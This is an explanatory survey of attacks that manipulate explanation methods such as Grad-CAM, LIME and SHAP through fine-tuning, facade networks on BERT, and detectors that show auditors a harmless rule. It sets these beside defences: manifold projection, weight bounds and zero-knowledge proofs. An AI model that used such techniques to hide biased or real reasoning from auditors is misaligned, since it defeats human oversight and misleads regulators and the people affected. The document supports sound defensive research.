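A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that active fooling would carry over to "any two objects in the same image", because the experiment used a single pair of classes and artificial composites. The circus photograph is some evidence against this doubt, but it's only one picture. The experiment shows that a complete swap is possible but gives little idea of how often it would succeed with other objects.

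Heo and colleagues measured accuracy on all 50,000 validation photographs. Top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network ranks the correct label first, fell at most from 72.4% to 70.4% for VGG19, from 76.1% to 73.0% for ResNet50 and from 74.4% to 71.7% for DenseNet121. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the top five, fell by at most 1.6 points. Swapping ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps reduced top-1 accuracy the least, by 0.2 points. A regulator who never saw the original network would have no reason to find any of these figures suspicious.

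Heo and colleagues checked whether the loss of accuracy fell mainly on the two swapped classes and concluded that the errors were spread over all 1,000. That conclusion may understate the damage to the swapped classes in VGG19. After the swap of its relevance maps, top-5 accuracy on firetrucks dropped from 94% to 78%. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the drop amounts to eight photographs and could partly be chance. But VGG19 was also the network on which active fooling worked best.

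### Checking with a second explanation method

Computing a second map with a different method might help a cautious viewer, depending on which method the attacker targeted. The next table gives the success rates in per cent for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, in that order, on the method the attacker did not target.

| Fooling | Relevance targeted, Grad-CAM viewed | Grad-CAM targeted, relevance viewed |
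|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.8 / 42.1 / 35.7 | 5.8 / 0.8 / 0.4 |
| Top-k | 31.5 / 46.3 / 62.3 | 30.9 / 5.3 / 1.9 |
| Centre of mass | 49.9 / 66.4 / 66.8 | 66.3 / 0.8 / 21.8 |
| Active, "elephant" map | 96.5 / 90.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Active, "firetruck" map | 96.5 / 75.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

Attacks on relevance maps often fooled Grad-CAM as well. On ResNet50, active fooling worked far better on Grad-CAM than on the relevance maps it targeted. Attacks on Grad-CAM rarely fooled relevance maps, with VGG19 the main exception. So an attacker who doesn't know which method a viewer will use should probably target relevance propagation, and a viewer who has a Grad-CAM map would benefit from computing a relevance map too. A low rate in the table means only that the attack didn't achieve its goal on the second map, which may still have changed.

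Heo and colleagues point out that all these methods use gradients in some form, which would explain why fooling carries over between them. They don't explain the asymmetry. Results were erratic for plain gradients, which they viewed but never targeted in this comparison. After location fooling aimed at Grad-CAM, 92.1% of DenseNet121's gradient maps counted as fooled, but none of the other two networks' maps did. The published tables don't include results for the original networks, so it's hard to say how much of the 92.1% came from fine-tuning.

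### Whether the reasoning changed too

One objection is that fine-tuning may have changed what the image networks relied on, so that their strange new maps described them accurately. In the small example above, fine-tuning turned $3a + b$ into $2.5b$, and a map that leaves out $a$ is then correct because the model no longer uses $a$.

Heo and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the image. The procedure blanks out regions one at a time, starting with those that a map ranks highest, and records how far the class score falls. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages the falls over $K$ removals:

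$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. If the score falls from 10 to 6 and then to 4, the AOPC is about 3.3. If it falls only to 9 and then to 8, the AOPC is 1, and the map was a worse guide to what mattered. In the small example, setting $a$ to zero at $(1, 2)$ lowers the output of $3a + b$ by 3 and leaves $2.5b$ unchanged. A network that had really abandoned its old evidence would react just as little to losing it.

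Heo and colleagues tested a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had altered by top-k fooling. They removed regions from 10,000 photographs and averaged the results. Removing regions in the order of the original map degraded the predictions of the original and manipulated networks almost equally. Removing them in the order of the fooled map degraded both networks' predictions less than removing regions at random. The fooled map was therefore false, because the manipulated network still depended on parts of the image that the map marked as less important.

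This is good evidence for one network and one kind of passive fooling. Heo and colleagues ran no such test on the swapped maps, but their accuracy figures show that the network cannot have been relying on firetrucks to recognise elephants. After the swap, VGG19 still had the right label among its top five guesses for 96% of the elephant photographs in ImageNet, few of which can have contained a firetruck.

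One of the NeurIPS reviewers raised the possibility that the layer Grad-CAM displays could hold useful information outside the places where the objects appear. Each position in a late layer combines signals from a large part of the photograph, so fine-tuning might move evidence about the streetcar into positions along the edge. A highlighted border would then be accurate about the layer, but it would still mislead most readers, because people normally lay a Grad-CAM map over the photograph and assume that the highlighted pixels mattered.

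Piland and colleagues consider pixel removal and insertion tests unsuitable for studying passive fooling, because these tests measure how predictions respond to changed pixels and the attack alters only the explanation. That is a fair reason not to use them to measure how much a map has changed. But checking whether the new map is false requires comparing it with the network's behaviour, and removing pixels does that.

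### Attempts to expose or prevent the fooling

Adding a little random noise to an image can expose some adversarial inputs, because their effect depends on very precise pixel values. Heo and colleagues instead added noise to the weights of a ResNet50 that they had manipulated so that its relevance maps highlighted the image border. As they increased the noise, the manipulated network's accuracy fell much like the original's, so the noise did not reveal the manipulation. The manipulation's success rate changed little, so the noise did not undo it either.

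Another NeurIPS reviewer asked about the more obvious remedy of training the suspect network again on the original data with the ordinary loss. The published experiments do not settle whether this works, which matters mostly to people who buy or download a network and have suitable training data.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause mistakes, makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, but it may not make the maps harder to change. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 this way, then applied location fooling to its Grad-CAM maps while continuing the adversarial training. The highlights in their example maps moved to the border, and accuracy held steady on both ordinary and attacked photographs. They give no success rate for this experiment.

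SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Heo and colleagues applied location fooling to VGG19's plain gradient maps and checked the effect on its SmoothGrad maps. By the time the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly fooled, the network had lost around 10% of its top-5 accuracy, much more than in any of the other attacks. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, so an attacker has to change the network's gradients over a whole neighbourhood of that image. One NeurIPS reviewer, who had leaned towards rejecting the paper, called this result very important because it showed that SmoothGrad is more robust than other methods. But the penalty targeted plain gradients, and an attacker who put SmoothGrad itself into the penalty might fool it with a smaller loss of accuracy.

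### Newer networks and language models

Piland and colleagues repeated location fooling in 2025 with their own border mask. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one pass through the training data, which took about five hours per network on one graphics card. They then compared the Grad-CAM maps for 5,000 photographs before and after fine-tuning, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference was 0.10 for DenseNet121, 0.11 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.23 for ResNet50 and 0.25 for Inception-v3. A value of 0.25 corresponds to a typical difference of half the scale at each position. They did not compare the results with networks given an ordinary extra round of training, so extra training itself may account for some of the change.

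In another experiment, networks learned to tell real irises from six kinds of fakes and abnormal eyes, such as printouts and textured contact lenses. Networks that learned to highlight the border were 97.7% accurate, and those that learned to highlight what human experts had marked were 97.2% accurate, so teaching a network to produce useless maps did not visibly reduce its accuracy.

Language models called for another approach. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, report that fine-tuning in Heo and colleagues' style noticeably reduced accuracy on text in preliminary experiments. They used BERT, a language model with the transformer architecture, and left its task training alone. Next to it they trained a small second transformer, the facade, to minimise

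$$-\lambda_g \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H(g)$$

where $a_j$ is the share of the gradient map that falls on word $j$, and $A$ is the set of words the attacker wants to highlight. $H(g)$ is the entropy of the facade's predictions, which is highest when it gives every class the same probability. Adding the facade's output to BERT's therefore hardly affects the prediction, but the facade's gradients swamp BERT's. A function can be steep and nearly constant at once: $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ never strays more than 0.001 from zero, yet its slope at $x = 0$ is 1.

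Wang and colleagues merged the two networks layer by layer into one that loads and runs as a standard BERT-large. On sentiment analysis, the merged network gave the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, a stricter test than comparing their accuracy. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the first word, usually irrelevant, got the highest score.

| Explanation method | Original BERT | With facade |
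|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3 | 99.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9 | 98.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The facade was less effective on question answering, where the first word ranked highest in 49% of the gradient maps. Still, the sentiment result weakens the case that SmoothGrad is robust in general. The facade's slopes presumably stay large over a wider area than SmoothGrad's noise covers. Integrated gradients resisted the facade because of completeness, which requires its scores to add up to a change in output that the facade barely affects. But when Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT itself to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest in 48% of the integrated-gradients maps for sentiment, though in only 6% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

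Wang and colleagues also hid a bias. They trained BERT to tell biographies of surgeons from those of physicians, after removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that the network would rely on gender. Gradient maps scored gender pronouns 15% above the average word. After the network was merged with the unchanged facade from the sentiment task, the pronouns scored 56% below average. Although the facade only highlighted common words such as "the" and "of", an auditor would have wrongly concluded that gender hardly mattered. Integrated gradients still scored the pronouns 54% above average. Wang and colleagues note that an auditor could try to remove a facade by further training, but if the map then changed, the auditor could not tell whether the training had exposed a manipulation or simply altered the model.

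Some people explain transformers by displaying attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to the next layer. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes training BERT to manipulate these weights directly. The experiment divides the words into permissible and impermissible ones and blocks the exchange of information between the two groups, so a permissible word cannot carry information from an impermissible one. An impermissible word can influence the prediction only through the attention it gets from one special position, which feeds the classifier.

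*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* demonstrates targeted manipulation of saliency maps for CLIP, a newer model that matches pictures with text, by changing the input rather than the weights.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) adapts Heo and colleagues' objective to manipulate feature visualisations instead of saliency maps. Feature visualisations are synthetic images that show what activates a particular part of a network. This version trains the fine-tuned network to match the original network's outputs rather than the correct labels, so it learns to copy even the original's mistakes. This would make the replacement harder to notice.

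Fine-tuning can also fool LIME, which needs no gradients. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, exploit the fact that LIME calculates its scores from a network's probabilities, while accuracy depends only on the final label. A network labels a picture "otter" whether it gives that class a probability of 0.9 or 0.6, so an attacker can change the probability without changing the accuracy. If the attacker trains the network to be more confident whenever a meaningless corner of the picture is visible, LIME will highlight the corner. With attacks of this kind, Hegde and colleagues made LIME's explanations uninformative for an entire model, and in another version hid the features that decided an unfair model's predictions.

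## Why a model can keep its predictions and change its maps, and how to defend against it

Heo and colleagues found their manipulated networks by experiment, which doesn't establish whether such a network exists for every model and every map. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that for any classifier there is another that behaves identically on the data but produces almost any map an attacker chooses. Their proof assumes that realistic inputs fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, look like static, and a model's behaviour on static doesn't affect its accuracy.

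### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a form has two fields for the same number, so that every input satisfies $a = b$. Let one model be $f = a$ and another be $f' = a + c(b - a)$, where $c$ can be any number. The two models give the same output on every completed form because $b - a$ is zero. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1 - c, c)$.

| $c$ | Gradient map | Output at $(2, 2)$, a real input | Output at $(2, 0)$, an impossible one |
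|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 0 |
| 1000 | $(-999, 1000)$ | 2 | −1998 |

With $c = 1$, all the importance moves from $a$ to $b$. Changing $c$ can't produce every map, because raising both inputs by 1 must raise the output by 1, so the two scores always sum to 1. Integrated gradients with the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives $(2 - 2c, 2c)$ at the point $(2, 2)$. Completeness doesn't prevent the manipulation here, because it requires only that the scores sum to 2, however that total is split between the inputs.

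Ordinary training doesn't determine $c$ either. If a model $w_1 a + w_2 b$ learns from data with $a = b$, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training from the weights $(0.5, -0.5)$ ends at $(1, 0)$, while training from $(-0.5, 0.5)$ ends at $(0, 1)$. Someone who chooses the starting weights can therefore choose the map without tampering with the data or the training procedure.

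Each of these maps correctly describes its own function, but whether a function uses $a$ or $b$ affects its output only on forms that nobody will ever submit.

### The theorem and its proof

Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions, inside an input space with $D$ dimensions, and that $d$ is much smaller than $D$. They also assume that the model's gradient is bounded, which lets them rescale all scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For any model $f$ and any target map $h^t$, there is then a second model $\tilde f$ such that, at every point $x$ of $S$,

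$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big( g(\tilde f, x)_i - h^t(x)_i \big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

The proof starts near a single data point and picks new coordinates. The first $d$, written together as $u$, run along the surface. The others, $z_1$ to $z_{D-d}$, lead away from it and equal zero on it. The second model adds a term for each coordinate that leads away:

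$$\tilde f(u, z) = f(u) + \sum_{j} v_j(u) \, z_j$$

The added terms are zero on the surface, so the output there is unchanged. But the slope in each of these directions is now $v_j(u)$, which the attacker can choose separately for each point on the surface. In the example, $b - a$ is the coordinate that leads away from the data, and $c$ is the chosen slope.

A curved surface needs many such local patches, which the proof blends with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. All patches have the same value on the surface, so the blend keeps that value and the chosen slopes. The slopes in $D - d$ directions match the target exactly, and each of the remaining $d$ differs from it by at most 1, so the average squared difference is at most $d/D$.

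For FashionMNIST, a collection of 784-pixel pictures of clothes, Anders and colleagues used an estimate of 30 dimensions. That makes $d/D$ about 0.04 and leaves about 96% of the directions free. The theorem covers plain gradients, gradient times input and, for networks with ReLU units, the variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that reduces to gradient times input.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable smooth function exists, but not that a network of a given size can compute it or that training will find it. It also assumes that the data lie on a surface, which is an idealisation. Real photographs contain sensor noise and compression artefacts, and each picture that lies off the surface constrains the model slightly in a direction that the theorem treats as free. I expect this to limit real attacks somewhat, though the experiments below suggest that it doesn't stop them.

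Agreement at every point on the surface also does not meet the stricter standard that Noppel and Wressnegger set for manipulated models, which they define over the complete input space. The models $a$ and $b$ fail it at $(2, 0)$. Somebody with access to both could discover this by trying impossible inputs, but a customer or regulator usually has only one.

The same freedom creates a problem for well-meant training. Some developers add a penalty to the loss so that the map highlights the object and ignores the background, hoping that the model will stop relying on the background. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this closely resembles deliberate manipulation, and ask whether the model learns to avoid the background or the developers have accidentally forged its map. In the two-input example, a penalty on the score of $a$ would turn the model $a$ into the model $b$. The map would look fixed,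 but the model's predictions on real forms would not change.

### A biased bank and a picture of the number 42

Anders and colleagues illustrate the attack with an imaginary bank whose model scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient map exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third field, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is therefore zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision.

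| Gradient map | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Either model, after projection | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

Gender's share of the total absolute score falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. The applicants in this demonstration are synthetic. Anders and colleagues first tried two real credit datasets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results.

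Switching only the gender field and running the model again would still expose this bank, because the score before conversion to a probability moves by 1.8 in both versions. The manipulated model is also fragile, because an error of 0.001 in the tax field shifts the score by 1. A more careful bank could multiply by 10 instead of 1,000, which gives the weights $(0.9, 4.1, -10)$. Gender's share would then be 6%, and small errors would do little harm.

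For image networks nobody can write down the second model directly, so Anders and colleagues trained it, much as Heo and colleagues did. Their objective compares the new network's outputs with the original's and the new maps with a target:

$$\sum_i \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - f_{\theta'}(x_i) \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i \lVert g(f_{\theta'}, x_i) - h^t \rVert^2$$

They manipulated small convolutional networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST, and a VGG16 for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), using the weight $\gamma = 4$ and a picture of the number 42 as the target. On test images, the maps showed a 42 whatever the picture contained, and the structural similarity between map and target was around 0.8. In their examples, the maps from a single manipulated network showed the number under plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

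Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changes by about 0.2%, which fits their results on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR10, their table shows a larger drop, from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, depending on the explanation method. These losses are still small, and smaller than the worst in Heo and colleagues' experiments, although those networks had the harder task of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Making the map for a picture of a shirt show a 42 demonstrates control over the map. The 42 itself would fool nobody, but an attacker could replace it with a plausible false map.

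### Projecting the map onto the data

Two models that agree everywhere on the data must also have the same slopes along the data. Anders and colleagues therefore propose keeping only that part of the map. If the unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$ span the directions in which realistic inputs vary around $x$, the projected map is

$$\hat g(f, x) = P \, g(f, x), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^\top$$

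When $a = b$, the only such direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and projecting replaces both scores with their average. The maps $(1, 0)$ and $(1 - c, c)$ both become $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every $c$. In the bank example, the projection removes the huge scores for income and taxes, and gender ranks first again.

The calculation needs an estimate of the data manifold. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues took each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. They chose 30 by checking how well the surface could reproduce the images. This failed on CIFAR10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours usually show something different. For that dataset, they trained an autoencoder for each class, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and small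 changes to the code show which changes to the image are realistic. Anders and colleagues say that doing the same for large datasets such as ImageNet would be challenging and require a lot of computation, and they leave it to future work.

After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike and were less noisy than ordinary gradient maps. The theory also explains the lower noise. Training leaves the slopes in directions that lead away from the data more or less random, and the projection removes them.

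An attacker who knows about the defence could train against the projected maps directly. Anders and colleagues tried this and found projected maps considerably harder to manipulate, even after they raised $\gamma$ from 4 to 9. This is more convincing evidence than a test against an attacker unaware of the defence. But the guarantee is exact only when the estimated surface is exact, and it is even looser for integrated gradients, because the path from the baseline to the input passes through unrealistic images. For those images, Anders and colleagues reuse the projection computed at the input, mainly because it worked in their experiments.

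The projection also discards information that some viewers want. If an occupation field correlated perfectly with gender, a model that used only gender would get a projected map with equal scores for both fields. That map fairly summarizes how the model's decisions vary across real applicants, but a regulator enforcing a ban on using gender as an input would need to know which field the model uses. The regulator would also need trustworthy data. If the bank scrambled the tax figures in the records it handed over, income and taxes would seem to vary independently, the projection would remove nothing, and the misleading map would return.

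### The same gap in LIME and SHAP

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on are unrealistic. To explain the form $(2, 2)$, they may blank out $b$ and ask about $(2, 0)$, where the model $a$ outputs 2 and the model $b$ outputs 0. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) exploits this with an attack that works on any kind of model. The attacker alters real records in the way the explanation method would, and trains a detector to tell the altered copies from the originals. The finished model is

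$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is biased and $\psi$ is a harmless rule based on some unrelated field. Real people get decisions from $f$, while LIME and SHAP mostly see $\psi$.

The original experiments used records for predicting reoffending (the COMPAS dataset), violent crime and credit risk. LIME and SHAP ranked race or gender first for the biased models but shifted importance to unrelated fields for the disguised ones. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with the original code and got nearly identical results. The attack's success depends on the quality of the detector, which they measured by its F1 score, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed copies and false alarms. LIME failed abruptly once the score passed about 0.75, while SHAP failed gradually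 from about 0.5. False alarms also weaken the attack, because a real applicant whom the detector mistakes for a copy gets the harmless rule's decision.

### Defending methods that query the model

One remedy, which Baniecki and Biecek list among the proposed defences as focused sampling, is to make the altered copies more realistic. The detector then cannot tell them from real records, so the model outputs $f$ on them too. But drawing realistic copies takes a good model of the data, the same requirement that makes projection difficult. Realistic copies also create ties, because when every sample satisfies $a = b$, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the model's outputs perfectly. A version of LIME that breaks ties by minimizing the sum of squared weights would return $(0.5, 0.5)$, in agreement with the projection. If it minimized the sum of absolute weights instead, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and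 everything between them would be equally good, and the map would depend on a detail of the software.

A more specific way to fill in missing fields for SHAP is to use knockoffs, which are synthetic values generated so that swapping any fields with their knockoffs leaves the statistical pattern of the data unchanged. If the generator is accurate, a detector can't tell the swapped data from the real data. Duplicated fields are again a problem. Because $a$ and $b$ are always equal, a swap must keep them equal, so the knockoff for each has to equal the other. Replacing either field then changes nothing, and both get a score of zero although the output is 2. Fields that are strongly but imperfectly related would presumably lose much of their credit in the same way.

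An auditor can also keep the same sampling and look for abnormal outputs. For each query, the auditor finds the nearest real records and checks whether the model's output is unusual for them. Many unusual outputs suggest a disguised model, and the auditor can discard those queries before computing the map. This works best against crude manipulation. At the impossible input $(2, 0)$, the nearest real form is $(1, 1)$, for which every model in the earlier table outputs 1. The model with $c = 1000$ outputs −1998, which is clearly abnormal. Models $a$ and $b$ output 2 and 0, which are equally far from 1, so the check gives no reason to suspect one more than the other. Models that nobody has manipulated can also produce odd outputs on unrealistic inputs, because their training didn't cover such inputs.

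Chauhan and colleagues propose multiplying each field's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined more slowly than LIME's. This probably works because the method that the attacker has not fooled assigns nearly all the importance to race, so the product for every other field stays small. But an attacker who reduces race's score to zero in either method also reduces it to zero in the combination. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive one, which would turn evidence against a decision into evidence for it. They tested the combination only against detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, and acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector built for the combination.

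### Bounds that hold over a set of weights

Wicker and colleagues bound how far the gradient map can differ among all networks whose weights lie within a stated distance of the original's. They give each weight an interval instead of a single value, then calculate the range of scores that can result.

For the model $w_1 a + w_2 b$ with weights $(1, 0)$ and a tolerance of 0.1 on each weight, the score of $a$ stays between 0.9 and 1.1 and the score of $b$ between −0.1 and 0.1. This certifies that $a$ ranks first for every model within the tolerance. The manipulated model $b$ has weights $(0, 1)$, which each differ from the original by 1, ten times the tolerance. A tolerance of 1 would include it, but the scores could then range from 0 to 2 and from −1 to 1, so neither feature would be guaranteed to rank first.

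The ranges widen with depth. If a signal passes through ten weights of 1 in a row, its gradient is their product, and a tolerance of 0.1 on each weight lets that product be anything from 0.35 to 2.59. These bounds therefore suit small changes of known size, such as rounding the weights to save memory. They offer little protection against someone who can choose the weights freely, and an auditor who never saw the original network does not know where to centre the intervals.

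### Proving which model produced a map

All these defences assume that the auditor's map comes from the model that makes the decisions. A company that keeps its model secret could instead compute the map from a different one. It could also stay technically honest but choose the most convenient explanation. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe how a provider can switch explanation methods, adjust a method's settings or rerun a random method until it likes the result. Suppose race ranks first in 80% of LIME's runs. In ten runs, the provider has an 89% chance of getting at least one map in which race doesn't rank first.

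Cryptography can close these loopholes without revealing the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that hides the model's weights but fits no other weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, a customer can then check that the company did a calculation correctly with the committed weights, while learning nothing else about them. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines the two for LIME.

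In their system, a bank commits to its weights and a secret random number before it sees any applications. LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment. An applicant sends a form and another random number, and the sum of the two numbers determines which altered copies of the application LIME will use. Neither side can steer the sampling, so the bank cannot keep rerunning LIME until race disappears from the explanation. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a proof that it drew the copies correctly, ran the committed model on each one and fitted the linear model properly.

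Proving every step of the fitting would be slow, so the proof only checks the result. For this kind of fit, a second formula gives a value that is never higher than the lowest achievable error. If the bank's fit has an error of 5.01 and the second formula gives 5.00, the bank's error is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable, however the bank found the fit.

Yadav and colleagues tested small networks (two layers of 16 units) and forests of five or six decision trees on three credit and income datasets with 14 to 23 fields. With 300 altered copies per explanation, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a network, and the applicant needed 0.12 seconds to check it. They also tested a variant that first moves to a nearby point where the decision flips, because LIME has little to explain when all the copies get the same decision. Producing a proof for that variant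 took nearly five minutes.

In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) did something similar for saliency maps of images. Their network compares satellite photographs of a piece of land to decide whether its owner has earned carbon credits, and a jury can ask for a map if someone disputes the decision. They chose Score-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that masks the photograph with each activation grid and weights the grid by how the output changes. It needs no gradients, which take a lot of computation to prove.

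Esposito and colleagues' two networks had 463 and 23,365 parameters, while VGG19 has more than 100 million. Proving a single output of the larger of the two took 18 to 32 minutes on a laptop. For the map, combining the proofs for all the masked photographs took more than two hours, though checking the result took under a second. They also compute the activation grids outside the proof and publish only a fingerprint of them. The fingerprint fixes which grids went into the map, but someone must still recompute the grids to confirm that the network produced them.

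Even a flawless proof of this kind only establishes which model the map explains. If the bank commits to the model $b$ instead of $a$, it can honestly prove that the gradient map is $(0, 1)$. If it commits to a model with a built-in detector, it can honestly prove that the LIME explanation shows no sign of race. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a company from training a model with biased predictions and innocuous explanations. They suggest that preventing this would require a proof of how the company trained the model.

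### Proving how the model was trained

Proofs of training are harder to produce because training is long, often random and far more complex than computing one output, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds a model from many decision trees. The company must prove that it knows a dataset from which the declared training procedure produces the committed model. This would rule out adding a detector to a finished model, or secretly adding a penalty for the map during training.

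For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) prevents a trainer from swapping the weights, changing the declared architecture or objective, or overstating how well the weights perform on a public text dataset. The last guarantee would not distinguish models $a$ and $b$, since they perform equally well on all real data.

An attacker can also doctor the training data without changing the training procedure. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) engineered training data so that an honestly trained model scored over 99% on an audit dataset and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They studied audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy, but the method should also work on explanations. A company could add LIME-style copies to its training data,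 label them with the harmless rule, and train the model as usual so that it learns both behaviours.

Luck and colleagues recommend auditing with data that are independent of the model and its training set. Such an audit exposes a model that behaves well only on the audit data, but it cannot expose the model $b$, which matches the model $a$ on every real form, including new ones.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit that may offer a way around this. The company commits to its training data and its weights, and proves that training on this data produced those weights. Auditors can then request any calculation on both, with a proof that the company did it correctly. In principle they could request a projected map, which is the same for $a$ and $b$. For photographs, though, computing the proof would add to the 48 hours that Anders and colleagues needed to estimate the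 manifold of CIFAR10.

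## Perturbing the input to change its map

Proofs about a model give no protection against someone who alters the input image instead of the model. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an imperceptible change to a photograph can move the highlights in its saliency map without changing the predicted class. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, making one photograph's map match that of an unrelated photograph.

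### Small steps under a cap

Ghorbani and colleagues look for the perturbation $\delta$ that changes the map most:

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The model must also predict the same class for the perturbed picture as for the original. $D$ grows as the perturbed picture's map becomes more different from the original map. The cap $\epsilon$ is the most any single pixel value may change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

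The attacker approaches this maximum in small steps:

$$x^{(p)} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon \Big( x^{(p-1)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D\big) \Big)$$

At each step, the attacker calculates how $D$ would respond to a slight change in each pixel, moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $D$, and clips any pixel that has passed the cap. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps of size 0.5 and kept the image with the largest $D$ among those the network still assigned to the original class. Because the attack considers the prediction only in this final selection, the network's confidence can change. It rose in the three examples they use to introduce the attack.

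To calculate the steps, the attacker needs the derivative of the map. For gradient maps, this is a second derivative of the network. In a ReLU network it is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while calculating the steps. The perturbed images also fooled the original ReLU network's saliency maps.

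The attack has three versions, which differ only in $D$:

| Version | What $D$ measures | What happens to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | How little score remains on the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest | The old highlights fade and others appear |
| Centre of mass | How far the map's balance point has moved | The highlighted area shifts |
| Targeted | How much score falls on a region the attacker has chosen | That region lights up |

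Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute values of the scores and scale them to sum to 1, so if one pixel's score falls, the scores of other pixels must rise.

They attacked a pretrained SqueezeNet, a small image network, on 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They also trained their own CIFAR-10 network, which reached 73% accuracy. The explanation methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation and passes back differences from a reference input.

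The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks changed the saliency maps far more than random noise with the same cap, and even a cap of 2 was enough to change the maps significantly. The two attacks were about equally strong as measured by overlap and rank correlation, but the centre-of-mass attack moved the map's centre of mass further. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to fool.

For the targeted version, Ghorbani and colleagues give examples instead of averages, because each photograph needs its own target region. In one example, the network correctly recognises a trailer truck. A perturbation capped at 8 moved the highlight to a cloud above the truck under all three explanation methods.

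### Results for each explanation method

Ghorbani and colleagues present their overlap and correlation results as curves. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (a different team from the one that built the facade for BERT) reran the top-k attack in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) and tabulated the results. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a pretrained ResNet50, and 500 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and a collection of flower photographs with a ResNet20. They ran 50 steps at each of four caps (2, 4, 8 and 16) and reported totals over the caps, which the table converts to averages. In each cell, the first number is their top-k score and the second is the Spearman correlation with the original map.

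| Pictures | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ($k = 1000$) | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| Flowers ($k = 80$) | 0.32 / 0.75 | 0.46 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 ($k = 20$) | 0.17 / 0.62 | 0.28 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.56 |

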